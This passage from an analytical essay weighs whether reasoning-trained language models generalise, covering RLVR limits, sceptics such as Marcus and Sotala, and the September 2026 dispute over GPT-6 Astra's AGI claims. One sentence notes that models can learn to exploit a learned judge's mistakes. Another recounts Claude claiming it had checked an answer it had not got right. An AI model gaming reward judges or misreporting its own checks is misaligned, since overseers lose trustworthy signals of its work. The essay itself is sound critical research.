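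Researchers could test this claim by extending the reasoning training while keeping the base model fixed. If the trained model kept improving in subjects it hadn't practised, beyond anything the base model could do with many attempts, solved examples or steering, the training would be adding skills. ProRL's gains on planning tasks are some evidence of this. But defenders of the claim need to say in advance how rarely a base model can succeed at a task and still count as having the skill. A base model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so without such a limit no result could count against the claim.

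### Variety of tasks, as in pretraining

Pretraining on text about almost everything produced models that could do many tasks they weren't specifically trained to do. Reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks might do the same. Lambert came close to this view when he replied to Yue and colleagues that scaling up reinforcement learning is crucial and can't be done with two narrow sets of maths problems.

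In an interview that Lambert quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described reasoning as "an emergent property" of outcome-based training at a larger scale, and expected models to combine it fluidly with everything else they do. This is only partial support, because he was talking about the amount of training more than its variety.

One weakness of the comparison with pretraining is that people had already written the text for pretraining, whereas developers must build each new kind of task and a way to check the answers. Lambert proposes using language models as judges. Better models would make better judges, which would then help train still better models. This could work, but a model can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, which is why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained R1-Zero.

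Researchers could test the claim by training copies of a model on 5, 50 and 500 kinds of task, each with the same total number of problems, and then testing them on kinds of task set aside beforehand. If those scores stopped rising as variety increased, or rose only for tasks that closely resembled the training tasks, the comparison with pretraining would look wrong. Advocates should say before the experiment how many kinds would be enough, because otherwise they could reply that 500 was too few.

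### McLaughlin's early forecast

In November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out, Aidan McLaughlin wrote in *The Problem with Reasoners* that reasoning models "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". He argued that reinforcement learning works best with clear and frequent rewards, which most subjects lack. He noted that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o on personal writing and no better on editing text, although it cost about six times more.

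His explanation has held up better than his forecast. The largest and most reliable gains are still in subjects with checkable answers. But reasoning models have also improved on tasks outside maths and code, and in matched experiments some of that improvement came from training on maths alone. His main evidence also compared two products that differed in more than reasoning training.

### Marcus and the edge of the training data

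The scientist and author Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. He contrasts them with people, citing his 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that standard networks of the time could not.

Marcus applied the argument to reasoning models in June 2025, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a Communications of the ACM column about Apple's puzzle study. If a model can't reliably solve Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, he wrote, its chances of reaching AGI seem "truly remote". Critics, including Khan and colleagues, have since weakened that evidence. But Marcus also makes a separate point, that users may see a model do well on an easy version of a problem and wrongly conclude that it has a general solution. More high scores on the easy version wouldn't show that it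 has one.

It is hard to tell which problems the training data cover, because nobody outside the companies knows everything in those data and researchers have no agreed way to decide whether a new problem is close enough to count as familiar. If Marcus classed a problem as outside the data whenever a model failed on it and inside whenever the model succeeded, no result could contradict him.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by choosing all of their small models' training data. They found that a skill carried over to a new setting only if pretraining had included enough simple problems from that setting. This supports a milder version of Marcus's view, that a model needs some exposure to a setting but not practice at every level of difficulty within it.

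### Sotala's sliding puzzle

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (2025), Kaj Sotala makes the most detailed sceptical case based on users' experience. One of his examples is a puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three board. A piece can slide only into an empty square next to it, and the model has to find the fewest moves to a target arrangement.

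Each piece needs at least as many moves as the number of rows and columns between its start and its target. Adding these for Sun, Leaf, Bell, Snake, Star and Flower gives

$$2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15$$

so no solution can be shorter than 15 moves, and an online solver found one of exactly that length. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves and called this the minimum "after careful consideration". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, claimed to have checked its answer several times, but pieces vanished from its board and reappeared.

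When Sotala instead first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the same board, and it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. The model had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it until he asked about the general method. Similarly, models given altered riddles often noted the changed condition and then ignored it in their answers.

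Sotala's other examples come from writing fiction with Claude. Claude gave a toddler the thoughts of an older child, and had federal agents pose as health inspectors although they had the legal authority to walk in. He thinks models often apply a stock pattern without looking closely at the situation, and that a general intelligence would have to notice when a pattern doesn't fit.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested sliding puzzles more systematically and without tools. In one condition, the researchers updated the board after every move and listed every legal move, but none of the four models solved a single puzzle. Losing track of the pieces therefore can't be the whole explanation. The models also chose moves that went in circles or made no progress.

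Sotala started with about 70% confidence that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture. While answering a comment, he wrote that he would consider the question from the opposite angle, then realised that doing so was a general habit that training could teach. A model could also learn to check each instruction in turn, or to check whether a new sentence contradicts an earlier one. He cut his confidence to 30% at most. This is a substantial concession, because such habits would catch many kinds of mistake beyond those he had listed. He still expected AGI to need at least a few more breakthroughs.

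### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument became much more public in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train Astra, posted that AGI had arrived.

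Huang did not define AGI this time, and his earlier definitions differed. In 2023 he described it as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level. According to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, a podcast host asked him in March 2026 about an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company, and he replied that AGI had been achieved. Marcus called the September post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

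Marcus (2026) was more positive about GPT-6 Astra itself. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he wrote that it looked "pretty impressive" and that its notes on objects and rules vindicated his long campaign for symbolic world models, which represent a situation explicitly. He considers the key question to be how robust this ability is, and he expected Astra to do best in areas with checkable answers. It is unclear whether Astra supports his earlier view that language models are not a direct route to AGI, because, as he complains, OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works. Astra may be an ordinary language model that learned to write good notes.

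At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI could do ten demanding tasks. On 6 September Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). The analyst firm Forrester objects, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. This criticism is fair, because a system could fail at things that almost no person can do and still be as general as a person, but it doesn't show that Astra is general.

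ARC Prize, whose test produced Astra's most famous score, declined to call the model AGI and pointed out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), says that the test covers one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. The tone varied even within OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

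OpenAI's definition of general intelligence gives more weight to performance at work than at games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ranked lower than Sol on a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These results suggest that Astra's large gain on unfamiliar games did not carry over to every kind of office work, but they can't show whether it meets OpenAI's definition because the tests don't compare it with human workers.

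Some economists look for evidence in financial markets instead. Roytburg (2026) explains in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates should reflect it. But interest rates reflect investors' expectations for the economy, so a general system might not move them much if it were too expensive or too slow to deploy.

### "It lost to its predecessor, so it isn't general"

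This inference depends on the premise that a general system never gets worse at anything. By that standard, Astra would fail on its customer support scores alone. People would fail too, since human experts also show the Einstellung effect, and the physicians who took the mARC test fell for many of its trick questions.

Marcus accepts that people have such limits and that many would fail at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But he argues that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that people fail mostly for lack of memory, which shouldn't stop a computer. This requirement is sensible for a system that runs a power grid, but it is stricter than matching a person. Lambert takes nearly the opposite view in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines*. He compares human reasoning to flapping wings, which early inventors copied and which inspired aircraft,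 but which are not how aircraft fly.

Failing to learn from repeated correction is stronger evidence against generality than making a mistake once. A doctor who falls for a trick question can usually see the error once a colleague explains it, and will probably remember it next week. Sotala quotes a user who repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe in the same way within one conversation, even though the user encouraged it to try something new.

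A pattern across many tasks would be stronger evidence than one loss. Reasoning training made several different models more likely to answer unanswerable questions, which points to a shared weakness. A commenter on Sotala's post played one game of chess against each of three models and found that GPT-4o held out longer than o3 and o4-mini, but three games are too few to show much about reasoning training.

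### "It can't exceed its base model, so it's a dead end"

Yang Yue, who led the study of repeated sampling, said that RLVR "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve". Even if that were always true, it would rule out a route to AGI only if base models stopped improving or could never solve a wide enough range of problems. In his remark, Altman assumes that developers will keep building larger base models.

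The inference also depends on each round of training starting from the same base model. Developers can put a reasoning model's successful solutions into the next base model's training data, which can make a skill that was rare in one generation common in the next. The Allen Institute did this when it included thinking traces in the middle stage of Olmo 3's base training.

Suppose a problem has two independent steps, and a base model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on simpler problems makes each step 90% reliable, the trained model will solve the whole problem 81% of the time. The training has only raised the success rate on steps the base model sometimes got right, but the trained model can now solve a problem that the base model realistically could not.

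This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a model can combine the steps once it has learned them separately. *OMEGA* found that models usually couldn't. The limit set by the base model is therefore an obstacle within one training run, and experiments are needed to show whether repeated rounds overcome it.

### "It scores highly on new tasks, so it is general"

A task can be new to a model without being a new kind of task. Success on new tasks supports a claim of general intelligence only if the developers did not train the model on close variants of the test, the model used a method that would work elsewhere, and the tasks represent everything that "general" should cover. Each condition can fail with the ARC grids. Models can train on millions of invented grids, some correct answers came from rules about arbitrary digits, and some models that did well on the grids did badly on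 the games.

Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, hold that reasoning is a learnable process of applying rules. On that view, a correct answer is incomplete evidence of reasoning, and a tester should also find out which rule produced it, as Beger and colleagues tried to do.

Companies can also raise a score by running a test repeatedly with slightly different prompts and software, then publishing the best result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suspect OpenAI of doing something like this. The company changed several of Astra's published figures after the launch. Such a score reflects how the model performs under ideal conditions, but users would need a general system to work under ordinary ones.

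### "The next model fixed it, so it was never a real limit"

Apple's team suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". LawrenceC responded in *Beware General Claims about 'Generalizable Reasoning Capabilities' (of Modern AI Systems)*, which warned against claims that broad. An earlier case gives some reason for caution. A researcher who commented on Sotala's post had collected the strongest examples he could find of tasks that language models couldn't do, and within four months the models had improved dramatically on them.

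A fix is evidence of general progress only if it also works on problems the developers didn't know about. Sotala takes the extreme view that success on his examples would provide "zero evidence", because companies could train on them as soon as they read his post.

How much a success should count depends on how easily a model could pass without any general improvement. Suppose someone gives a new model a 30% chance of having gained a general skill. A model with the skill passes the test 95% of the time, and a model without it passes with probability $q$. After a pass, the chance that the model has the skill is

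$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times q}$$

For a famous test that developers have probably trained on, $q$ might be 0.8, so a pass would raise the estimate only from 30% to 34%. For fresh problems of the same type, written after the model's release, $q$ might be 0.2, and a pass would raise the estimate to 67%. Sotala is therefore nearly right about his own published examples, but new examples of the same failures would still be informative.

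A later model can also work around a weakness that it still has. Soon after Sotala's post, readers reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini had found the 15-move solution. In at least two of these cases, the model wrote a program to search through the possible moves. That is enough for someone who just wants the puzzle solved. But seven months later, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* still found models failing at such puzzles without tools, so the weakness in planning remained.
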